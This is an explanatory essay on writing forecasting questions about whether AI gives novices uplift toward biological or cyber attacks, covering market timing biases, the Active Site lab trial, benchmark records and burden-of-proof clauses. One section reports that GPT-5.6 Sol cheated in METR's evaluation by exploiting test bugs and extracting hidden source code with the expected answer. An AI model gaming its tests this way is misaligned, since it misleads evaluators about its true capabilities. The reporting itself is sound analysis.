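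To see whether impatience affects ordinary forecasts, Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of event on Metaculus. The outcomes of 775 events, such as elections, became known on a fixed date. Another 798 could happen early but couldn't be ruled out early. Hoga and Lehmann left out questions that were not yet due, which avoids the bias Lehmann had found. When forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the events that could come early 17.1%.

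The two groups of events covered different topics, with far more elections among the fixed-date events. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to some forecasts so that the mix of topics matched. They also compared how each of 202 forecasters did on the two kinds of event. Neither check changed the findings much.

This is good evidence that forecasts are too high when only Yes can come early, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. By their formula, people would have to value an early score at least 60% more than a late one to forecast 25% when the true probability is 17.1%. Some people probably do, especially if they expect to lose interest in the site. But forecasters may also expect change to come sooner than it does, or fail to lower their forecasts enough as a deadline approaches. Either mistake would be more common for events without a fixed date, regardless of the topic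 or forecaster.

Hoga and Lehmann report further support for their explanation from events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, for which impatience should make forecasts too low. This check may not separate the two explanations, because many such questions could be about whether something will last, such as whether a leader will remain in office until a certain date. People who expect change too soon would also give those too low a probability.

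Whatever its cause, an error of this size greatly distorts any belief about uplift inferred from the forecast. With the chances of detection, publication and a false positive used above, a forecast of 25% implies that the forecaster puts the chance of uplift at 67%, while a forecast of 17% implies 40%. Each percentage point of error in the forecast therefore produces more than three points of error in the inferred belief.

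Organisers could reduce the incentive by releasing scores and prizes on a date fixed in advance, even if the answer is known sooner. Metaculus tournaments already pay their prize money this way, and Hoga and Lehmann expect that to reduce the distortion. But forecasters would have to wait longer for feedback, and many would still enjoy being right as soon as the news came out. Hoga and Lehmann conclude that rewarding honest forecasts of such events is inherently difficult.

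### Markets where a No share pays only at the deadline

Traders in a prediction market pay for their shares at the start, so waiting has a direct cost. Someone who buys a No share in a four-year uplift question can't use that money elsewhere until the deadline unless they sell the share, while a Yes buyer might be paid next month.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model markets in which every share pays on the same future date and traders earn no interest while they wait. Suppose traders need an expected return of at least 20% to make waiting worthwhile. If a Yes share costs 20 cents, they will buy it only if they think the probability of Yes is at least 24%. A No share costs 80 cents, so they will buy it only if they expect to get back at least 96 cents, which means they must think the probability of Yes is 4% or lower. Traders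 whose estimates fall between 4% and 24% buy neither share, including most of those who think 20% is too high.

The same thing happens in reverse at high prices. When Yes costs 80 cents, its buyers have to tie up most of the money, so many people who think the price is too low stay out. Prices therefore drift towards 50 cents, which makes Yes too expensive for unlikely events and too cheap for likely ones. This is called the favourite–longshot bias, after a similar pattern in betting on horse races.

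When only Yes can come early, the bias towards Yes can be stronger. In the earlier example with a 19% chance of Yes, suppose each period lasts two years. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would value a No share at 0.81/1.05⁴, or about 67 cents, because any payment is four years away. She would value a Yes share at about 16 cents, because more than half of its expected payment would come after only two years. She would therefore stay out of the market at any Yes price between 16% and 33%, which means she would correct a price three points too low but not one ten points too high.

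She might not have to wait four years. If no demonstration appears, the price of No should rise, and she could sell at a profit before the deadline. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves out such early sales. But she would need to find a buyer willing to wait out the remaining time, which is hard in a market with as little money in it as Manifold's question about novices.

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 1,787 markets from Intrade, a real-money exchange, with over 500,000 transactions. Most of the markets were about sport or politics, and all lasted about a month or longer. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. This bias toward 50% was stronger in political markets, where events priced at 20% happened only 10.9% of the time. It was also stronger when the contract had more than 100 days left to run, as expected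 if waiting causes the bias.

Waiting is unlikely to be the only cause, because the favourite–longshot bias also appears in horse races, where bettors get their money within minutes. The model also fails for the most likely events. If all traders needed a 20% return, nobody would pay more than about 83 cents for a share that pays at most a dollar. Traders on Intrade did pay more, and the prices closest to zero and one were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that some of those traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

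The more recent *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the wider literature on the accuracy of market prices as broadly positive but mixed. It cites Page and Clemen for the finding that the bias is worse when expiry is further away. Neither this summary nor the Intrade results separate contracts that can pay early on one side from contracts that pay on a fixed date, so the extra push towards Yes in the four-year example comes from arithmetic, not market data.

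For an unlikely event, the favourite–longshot bias and the longer wait for No both make the price of Yes too high. For Manifold's question about novices, at 70%, the bias would make the price too low, while the wait would still make it too high. Both effects may be weaker on Manifold because it uses play money, called mana, though mana tied up in one market is still unavailable for another.

A market could reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed. Page and Clemen trace the effect they found to the lack of interest payments, so a rate close to what traders could earn elsewhere should remove most of it. Shorter contracts would also help. If the four-year question were split into two-year contracts, the trader who could earn 5% elsewhere would value a No share in the first one at about 82 cents. She would then start correcting the price when it was about eight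 points too high, instead of 14.

### Direction and remedy of each distortion

| Distortion | Direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading P(Yes) as the probability of uplift | Usually makes uplift seem less likely than forecasters think, but the reverse if false positives or loose criteria are common | Ask separately about uplift, detection and publication |
| Averaging scores only over the time a question was open | Early forecasts too high | Fix the weight of each day in advance |
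| Checking calibration before all deadlines have passed | Forecasts look too low | Exclude questions that are not yet due, or ask for a probability for each year |
| Back-testing on questions that resolved early | AI forecasters look too accurate | Keep only questions for which every possible answer could already be verified |
| Forecasters' preference for early points | Forecasts too high | Release scores and prizes on a fixed date, which helps only partly |
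| Money tied up until the deadline | Low prices too high and high prices too low, with an extra push towards Yes if only Yes can pay early | Pay interest, or use shorter contracts |

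## Questions tied to a fixed test

A question writer can avoid most of these distortions by asking for the result of one specified test. The question "Will novices with AI do better than novices without it in the trial that reports in March 2027?" will be settled that March, whichever way the trial goes, whereas "Will anyone show by 2030 that AI helps novices?" could not resolve No in 2027. In a fixed-protocol test, the testers choose the model, participants, tools, budget and scoring before anyone knows the result, so nobody can redefine success afterwards.

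A No is also better evidence when it comes from a test. In the earlier example, a default No lowered the forecaster's belief in uplift from 60% to only 51%, while a null result from a suitable trial lowered it to 39%.

### What the protocol has to fix

The Active Site trial, in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI, came close to this standard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol registered publicly before the participants started. A question about a similar trial would need to specify everything in the first column below.

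| What to fix | Why it matters | What Active Site did |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer version may have new abilities | Used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and added new ones during the trial |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals can hide an ability | Left the safety filters off |
| Participants | Novices and experts need different help | Recruited adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques |
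| Tools | The control group should lack only the AI | Gave both groups the internet and an equipped laboratory |
| Budget | More time or computing raises success rates | Allowed 39 sessions of four hours |
| Attempts | A second try can turn a failure into a success | Set no limit |
| Scoring | Different measures can give opposite answers | Counted people who completed all three core tasks |
| Who runs it | Testers differ in skill and in freedom to publish | Ran it itself, with outside advisers |
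| Date | Methods of using a model improve | Ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| What happens if nobody runs it | A default No would bring back the old ambiguity | Not needed for a trial already under way; otherwise, annul the question |

Two of these were not completely fixed. Participants in the AI group gained access to a new OpenAI model on 7 August and a new Anthropic model on 18 August, so the result describes a changing set of models, one of which was available for only the last few days. The researchers also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They did this after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have been favouring either one. The change could still have raised both groups' success rates, which would matter to anyone who had forecast those rates under the original rule. A question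 writer should say which registered version applies and whether later amendments count.

The annulment rule has to cover tests that change as well as tests that never happen. In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in the coming year, including whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its safety policy, and the organisers cancelled the question. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they expected to mark the survey's question about CBRN weapons ambiguous too, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those dangers. Yet Epoch AI's later analysis of the survey lists the answer as Yes. Forecasters could reasonably have believed for months that their CBRN forecasts would never count.

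### The result of the Active Site trial

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Together they represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

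Four people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five who had only the internet.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |

If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well on all three tasks about 76% of the time. The researchers had chosen this as their main measure in advance, so the trial found no uplift.

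A looser question, such as "Will the trial find significant uplift on any task?", could have resolved Yes on the same data. Of the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But with several tasks and two ways of deciding whom to count, one significant difference could easily have come from chance.

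Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed, to 2.62, which would mean that it more than doubled their chances. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers decided on it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

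The statistical model's range of uplift for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62 times, is easy to confuse with its range for completing the whole core sequence, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives as 0.69 to 2.4 times. A question that asked for "the trial's estimate of uplift" would have had at least three possible answers: 0.79 from the raw completion rates, 1.32 from the model for the core sequence, and 1.42 for a typical task.

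### What this null result leaves open

The trial was too small to detect moderate uplift at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. A null result therefore had a 64% probability if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if it had no effect. If a forecaster had given each of those two possibilities a 50% chance, learning only that the difference was not significant should lower their probability of doubled odds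 to 40%. The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence against a smaller one that would still be useful.

Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that encouraging heavier use would have changed the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

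Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, not 21%.

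Choosing the pieces is work a computer can do, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled people. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the improved advice is a specific reason to expect a different result with newer models, and a new trial could test this.

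No published repeat of the trial was known as of December 2026. Active Site has committed to repeating the study, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future uplift studies could find.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares three groups: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were their median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

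| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated the novices' completion rates, with or without AI. Superforecasters came closest, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and none of the institute's comparisons between them was statistically significant.

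The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would make success twice as likely. The trial's raw ratio was 0.8, so the virologists were closer on the ratio even though they were furthest from both completion rates. A tournament that scored forecasts of relative uplift could have ranked them first.

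The institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

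These changes are small for a result that surprised most respondents, but small changes seem reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The forecasts also moved closer together, though the trial alone may not explain this, since the respondents had also seen each other's answers.

For a repeat of the trial with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6% and the AI group's true rate was 11%, a trial of the same size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A question about whether the 2030 repeat will find significant uplift would therefore probably resolve No even if these forecasters were right that AI helps. The question's writer could ask about the completion rates instead, or require a larger trial.

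### The best published score by a date

Many questions name a test but leave open who will take it and how often. The AI Digest survey asked forecasters to predict the best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The survey listed the best score at the time as 35%, and the median forecast was 62%. According to Epoch AI, the actual result was 82%, or about 33 of the 40 tasks.

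The best published score can only rise, because a poor result leaves the record unchanged and a single good one can raise it. The record also tends to be higher when more teams run the test. If ten companies have equally good models and luck moves each score up or down by about four points, the best of the ten will on average be about six points above their true level. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how many teams will try, how much effort they will make and whether they will publish, as well as how good the models will be.

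Part of the error came from the survey. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Added to the correct starting score, that gain would have given a forecast of 72%, so the mistake might explain half of the 20-point error.

Epoch AI suggests two other causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some thought the benchmark sounded hard and did not extrapolate from its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. This second group may have judged the models' abilities correctly and still given low forecasts.

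The rules for the matching market, Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, defined the scoring fairly carefully. An AI system could make up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams in hacking competitions can usually submit more than one answer. Its computing power could cost no more than a human's wages for the same task. Scores inflated by training on the answers would be adjusted or thrown out. But the rules allowed any model, any tools and any tester, so progress in any of these could raise the best score.

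The number of attempts could determine whether a score counted. On a software benchmark in the same survey, Binksmith and colleagues excluded a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because it was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests that would pick out the best answer. The score would have counted under the Cybench rule.

A question about the best score is useful for tracking the field's progress. To find out whether a particular model can do something, it is better to ask for that model's score in a named tester's next run, which can be lower than its previous score.

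### Three answers from the same runs

A question can remain undecided even when the model and the set of tasks are fixed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a 50% success rate instead of AISI's 80%. The model often cheated, and METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness.

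The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. The question "Will METR measure a time horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?" would resolve No under the first method and Yes under the other two.

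Counting the attempts as successes is defensible because an attacker would not care whether a model kept to a tester's rules, and finding hidden code is itself a kind of hacking. But a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the days of work the task represents, so counting it as a success would exaggerate what the model can do. Counting the attempts as failures could understate the model's abilities, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

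METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. A question writer could settle the scoring by specifying METR's standard method, which gives 11.3 hours. The writer would also need to decide in advance whether to count a figure that METR itself considers unreliable or annul the question. The protocol should also include the wording of the instructions, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

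OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the same evaluation, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result. But if a developer can block one answer and not the other, a question tied to its test is no longer symmetrical. Ideally, the tester should have a right to publish whatever it finds, or the question should at least treat a blocked report as grounds for annulment.

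### The price of a clear answer

A fixed test gives a clear answer to a narrower question. The Active Site trial tested whether novices with mid-2025 models could do certain laboratory tasks in eight weeks. Someone who wants to know whether AI helps attackers still has to judge how closely the trial resembles an attack.

The trial was easier than what an attacker would face in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But unlike an attacker, they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. He also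 stresses that this trial directly addressed only one threat, and that trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run.

The institute's forecasters treated the trial as relevant but far from decisive. Their median forecast for a major outbreak was 1.3% if 50% of participants in a repeat trial completed the core tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore raised the forecast about fourfold. Other safeguards come between the laboratory and an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives an expert forecast of 1.25% for the risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The forecast falls to 0.4% if AI companies also prevent jailbreaks and the law requires companies that sell synthetic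 DNA to screen customers and orders.

The narrower question is still often the better one, because people can agree on a trial's result while disagreeing about how well the trial represents attackers. An open-ended question combines both judgments in one forecast. However, readers may mistake a 5% forecast for one trial for a 5% forecast that AI helps attackers anywhere.

### Re-testing the same model

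A question writer can allow for better methods of using a model by scheduling repeat tests. For example, a question could ask how Model X will perform on the same task in June 2027, December 2027 and June 2028, using the best public tools on each date. Only the methods would change, so the results would show how much of the elicitation gap had closed.

The co-author writing for METR proposes something similar for new models, with a large trial about twice a year or, if the evidence is needed constantly, a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models appear. The first trial cost $1.9 million, so eight over four years would cost about $15 million. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since setting up the first trial took four people more than a year. He also says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. That would make it easier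 to keep an old model in a new trial, but measuring each model separately would still take dozens of extra participants.

Repeating a biology test requires new participants, because the old ones have already learned the tasks. It also requires a new control group, because novices' skills and online resources change. Hacking tests without human participants are much cheaper to repeat. In both cases the tester needs access to the old model, which its developer may withdraw.

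Each re-test should have its own question. If a significant result in any of eight trials were enough for a Yes, the chance of a false positive would rise to 34%.

### Paying people to find better methods

Another fix is an elicitation bounty, a prize for anyone who gets a specified model to pass a specified test within, say, three months. It lets people try methods that the official testers would not have thought of, so it may reveal some of what the tests all miss.

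An unclaimed prize is informative only to the extent that teams tried hard to win it. If 30 teams each had an independent 5% chance of finding a method that works, there would be a 79% chance that at least one succeeded. With three teams, the chance would be 14%. Thirty teams that all tried the same well-known trick would provide much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Organisers should therefore publish how many teams entered and how long they worked, and set a prize large enough to attract serious attempts.

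Bounties suit hacking better than biology. A computer can check whether someone has broken into a simulated network, but no responsible organiser would invite the public to attempt dangerous laboratory work. Organisers could use harmless substitute tasks and vet the entrants, but vetting would exclude some of the people whose ideas they wanted. They might also have to keep the winning method secret until the developer had fixed the weakness, so a forecasting question would need to let a trusted judge confirm a win without publishing the method.

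A bounty question is still one-sided, but its short window makes that less of a problem. An unclaimed prize is also much better evidence than four years in which perhaps nobody tried.

### Questions that depend on the test taking place

If nobody has promised to run a test, the writer can make the question conditional. An example is "If Active Site publishes a repeat of its trial by the end of 2027, will at least 15% of the AI group complete the core tasks?", which would be annulled if no repeat appeared. Forecasters could then predict only the result, and a separate question could cover the probability of a repeat.

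When a question is conditional on a trial taking place, that condition can itself be evidence of uplift. Suppose there is a 50% chance that new models give large uplift. Early signs of uplift lead a funder to pay for a trial 80% of the time if the models do give large uplift, and 40% of the time if they don't. A trial then takes place in 60% of cases, and the models give large uplift in two-thirds of those. An honest forecaster would put 67% on large uplift if the trial happens, but 50% overall. Someone who took the 67% as a forecast about new models in general would overestimate the chance of large uplift.

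Secrecy can distort the forecast in the other direction. If a trial that finds uplift is less likely to be published, a question conditional on publication will miss some Yes answers. It is safer to make the question conditional on the trial starting, and to have an independent person agree to report the answer even if the details stay secret. A funder could also remove the effect of early signs by choosing at random which proposed trials to fund, though few would want to.

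A high chance of annulment also discourages research, because few forecasters will spend a day on a question that has a 90% chance of being annulled. It does not change the best forecast under a proper scoring rule, since everyone gets the same score on an annulled question.

### Asking for a number

A small difference in the result can reverse the answer to a Yes-or-No question. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded in the Active Site trial, the group's success rate would have been 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%, and the answer to "Will the AI group do better?" would have changed from No to Yes.

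Numerical forecasts avoid this because they give a range of possible values. A forecaster might put the middle of the range at 10% and give a one-in-ten chance to anything above 25%. The scoring rule then rewards forecasts for being both close and suitably uncertain. The institute used such a rule to rank respondents by their forecasts on 12 questions.

The counts are also better evidence than the finding of "no significant difference". Nine people in the trial completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI had doubled the odds, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from the AI group, and the probability of this split would have been about 10%. If AI made no difference, the probability was about 25%. The forecaster who thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability that AI doubled the odds from 50% to about 29%, rather than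 to the 40% that "no significant difference" would justify.

The question writer should ask for the number of successes and participants in each group, since anyone can calculate a ratio or a difference from these. A ratio alone would not show how few people succeeded, and it would be undefined if nobody in the control group did.

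## Clauses that say who must prove what

A fixed test settles a narrow question, but judging whether AI helps attackers in general requires weighing evidence from many sources, much of it inconclusive. Question writers can handle this with a burden-of-proof clause, the part of the resolution criteria that specifies which answer needs evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody produces it. Changing that clause can move an honest forecast from 23% to 85% without changing the forecaster's view of the danger.

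### No unless shown, and Yes unless ruled out

Most uplift questions put the burden of proof on Yes. Manifold's question about novices and CBRN weapons resolves No unless one of the listed findings appears by the deadline. A question writer could reverse this by having the question resolve Yes unless a named body, such as AISI, rules out uplift by the deadline.

Consider again the forecaster who puts 60% on uplift. She forecast 23% when the burden was on Yes, because she doubted that anyone would both find the uplift and publish the result. Now suppose the burden is on No. She thinks the named body will rule uplift out in 30% of the cases where there is none and, by mistake, in 5% of the cases where there is some:

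P(No) = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15

Her forecast for Yes is therefore 85%. Out of 100 such questions, 85 would resolve Yes, but uplift would exist in only 57 of them. In the other 28 there would be no uplift, but the body would have been unable to say so. A Yes should raise her belief in uplift only from 60% to 67%. A No would lower it to 20%, because uplift would exist in just three of the 15 questions that resolve No. Under both clauses, the default answer is the less informative one.

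The answer to the reversed question depends heavily on how willing the body is to rule out uplift. If it never does, the answer will be Yes whether or not uplift exists. This could easily happen, since AISI doesn't think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. A developer allowed to rule out uplift from its own model might do so too readily. If it did so 30% of the time whether or not uplift existed, the forecast for Yes would be 70%, and a No would be no evidence about whether uplift existed.

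Reversing the burden of proof also reverses the timing problems. A ruling could resolve the question as No before the deadline, but Yes could not come until the deadline, so impatient forecasters would have a reason to give probabilities that are too low instead of too high. A ruling from 2027 might also be out of date by 2029 if someone has found a better way to use the model. The question writer can solve both problems by counting a ruling only if the body still stands by it at the deadline, because then neither answer can come early.

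### Three outcomes and a stated bound

Some questions should have a third answer for the cases where nobody has shown uplift and nobody has excluded it. With the same probabilities as before, and assuming that nobody shows uplift in a case where the named body excludes it, the three clauses compare like this:

| Clause | Answer | Chance of that answer | Probability of uplift after it |
|---|---|---|---|
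| No unless shown | Yes | 23% | 91% |
| No unless shown | No | 77% | 51% |
| Yes unless ruled out | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Yes unless ruled out | No | 15% | 20% |
| Three outcomes | Shown | 23% | 91% |
| Three outcomes | Excluded | 15% | 20% |
| Three outcomes | Undetermined | 62% | 58% |

"Undetermined" would be the most common answer, and it would barely change the forecaster's belief. It is still better than a No that readers mistake for reassurance.

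The third answer also reveals differences between forecasters that a yes-or-no question hides. The man who put only 27% on uplift, but expected most real uplift to be discovered, also forecast 23% when the burden was on Yes. If he agreed with her about how often the named body rules correctly and how often it rules mistakenly, he would put 23% on "Excluded" and she would put 15%.

The question needs a threshold for "Excluded", because no trial can exclude an arbitrarily small gain. Suppose the writer sets it at a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a task. The answer is then "Shown" if a trial's whole 95% interval is above 10 points, "Excluded" if the whole interval is below, and "Undetermined" if the interval includes 10 points.

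For the Active Site trial, a standard method for small samples puts the difference in completion rates between about −10 and +7 points. The trial would therefore rule out a 10-point gain but neither prove nor rule out a 5-point gain. It would also leave open whether AI doubled novices' chances, since the researchers' own interval for the ratio ran up to 2.4.

Testing a tight bound requires a large trial. If about 6% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of excluding a 5-percentage-point gain. That is more than four times the size of the Active Site trial. A question writer who doesn't check the required size could offer an "Excluded" answer that no affordable trial can reach.

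Developers sometimes rule out dangers, though often without a clear bound. Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1* quotes Google's assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of Google's danger levels concerned models that greatly speed up AI research. Google had no dedicated test for it yet, but the model did poorly compared with experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Google said the benchmark could "rule out" the level because the model "likely lacks the necessary capabilities". A forecaster would want to know what probability "likely" stands for and how large a speed-up RE-Bench could have missed.

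### Leaving it to a judge or a panel

Manifold's question about OpenAI's danger thresholds leaves the decision to its author, who will choose a threshold once they believe "with 90%+ confidence" that a model, released or not, has reached it before the others. The author also fixed the definitions as OpenAI had published them on 19 December 2023, so later policy changes don't affect the question.

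Forecasters can tell how much evidence the judge will want from a stated confidence threshold, but not from vague words like "significant". However, judges who are 85% sure and 5% sure are both below the threshold, so they have to give the same answer unless the question writer also asks for their probability.

A panel could apply the same standard to both sides, declaring uplift if it is 90% sure that uplift exists and excluding it if it is 90% sure that it doesn't. The two conclusions would still require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the panel starts out 60% sure that uplift exists, and each trial has a 60% chance of detecting real uplift and a 5% chance of a false positive. One positive trial would raise the panel's confidence to 95%, which is enough to declare uplift. Excluding uplift would take four independent null results, because three would leave its probability just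 above 10%.

If the panel also sees a 30% chance that all these trials would miss any uplift because they share a blind spot, no number of null results could bring its probability of uplift below 31%. The panel could declare uplift after a single trial but could never exclude it without a different kind of evidence. A writer who wants "Excluded" to be a real possibility should either accept lower confidence for it or ask about a gain large enough for the available trials to detect.

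Adding members to the panel may not make it much more reliable. If nine experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right 98% of the time. But if they all rely on the same few trials, they will tend to be wrong together, and the majority may do little better than a single expert.

A forecast of what a panel will decide is also different from a forecast of the truth. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running survey of experts on AI, asked respondents what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The institute then reported the answers as the probabilities that experts gave to those scenarios. Critics objected in late 2025 that the survey had not asked for those probabilities, and the institute changed the wording of its report.

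One critic compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's expected share of the vote with the chance of winning. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, and whose forecasts are typically off by two points, should put the chance of victory at about 99%. A forecaster might expect 55% of a panel to say that AI gives uplift, think it very likely that a majority will, and still believe that the majority will be wrong. Question writers should specify which of these three judgments they want, and people who cite the forecast should not present it as one of the others.

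### Developers that act when they cannot rule danger out

AI developers often reverse the burden of proof for their own models, adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous rather than waiting for proof that it is. A forecasting question that depends on what a developer declares can take on this reversed burden, even though its wording requires proof for a Yes resolution.

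Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after the bioweapon-planning trial whose result fell between its two thresholds. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic described the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". It added that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold that would require them, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The person who quoted it was confused about how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it treats as if it had. Anthropic can decide to apply the safeguards to a model before it knows whether the model has reached that level.

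OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI defined High biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said "we do not have definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but that OpenAI had "decided to treat this launch as High capability". Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used nearly identical wording for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering.

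OpenAI said it acted without proof because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several improvements that might each look minor could together take a model past that threshold. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss this cumulative effect. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by three percentage points, each increase might look harmless, but the total would be 15 points.

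The test results in the system card were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. It scored the highest so far on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert. SecureBio found it roughly as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that combined many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

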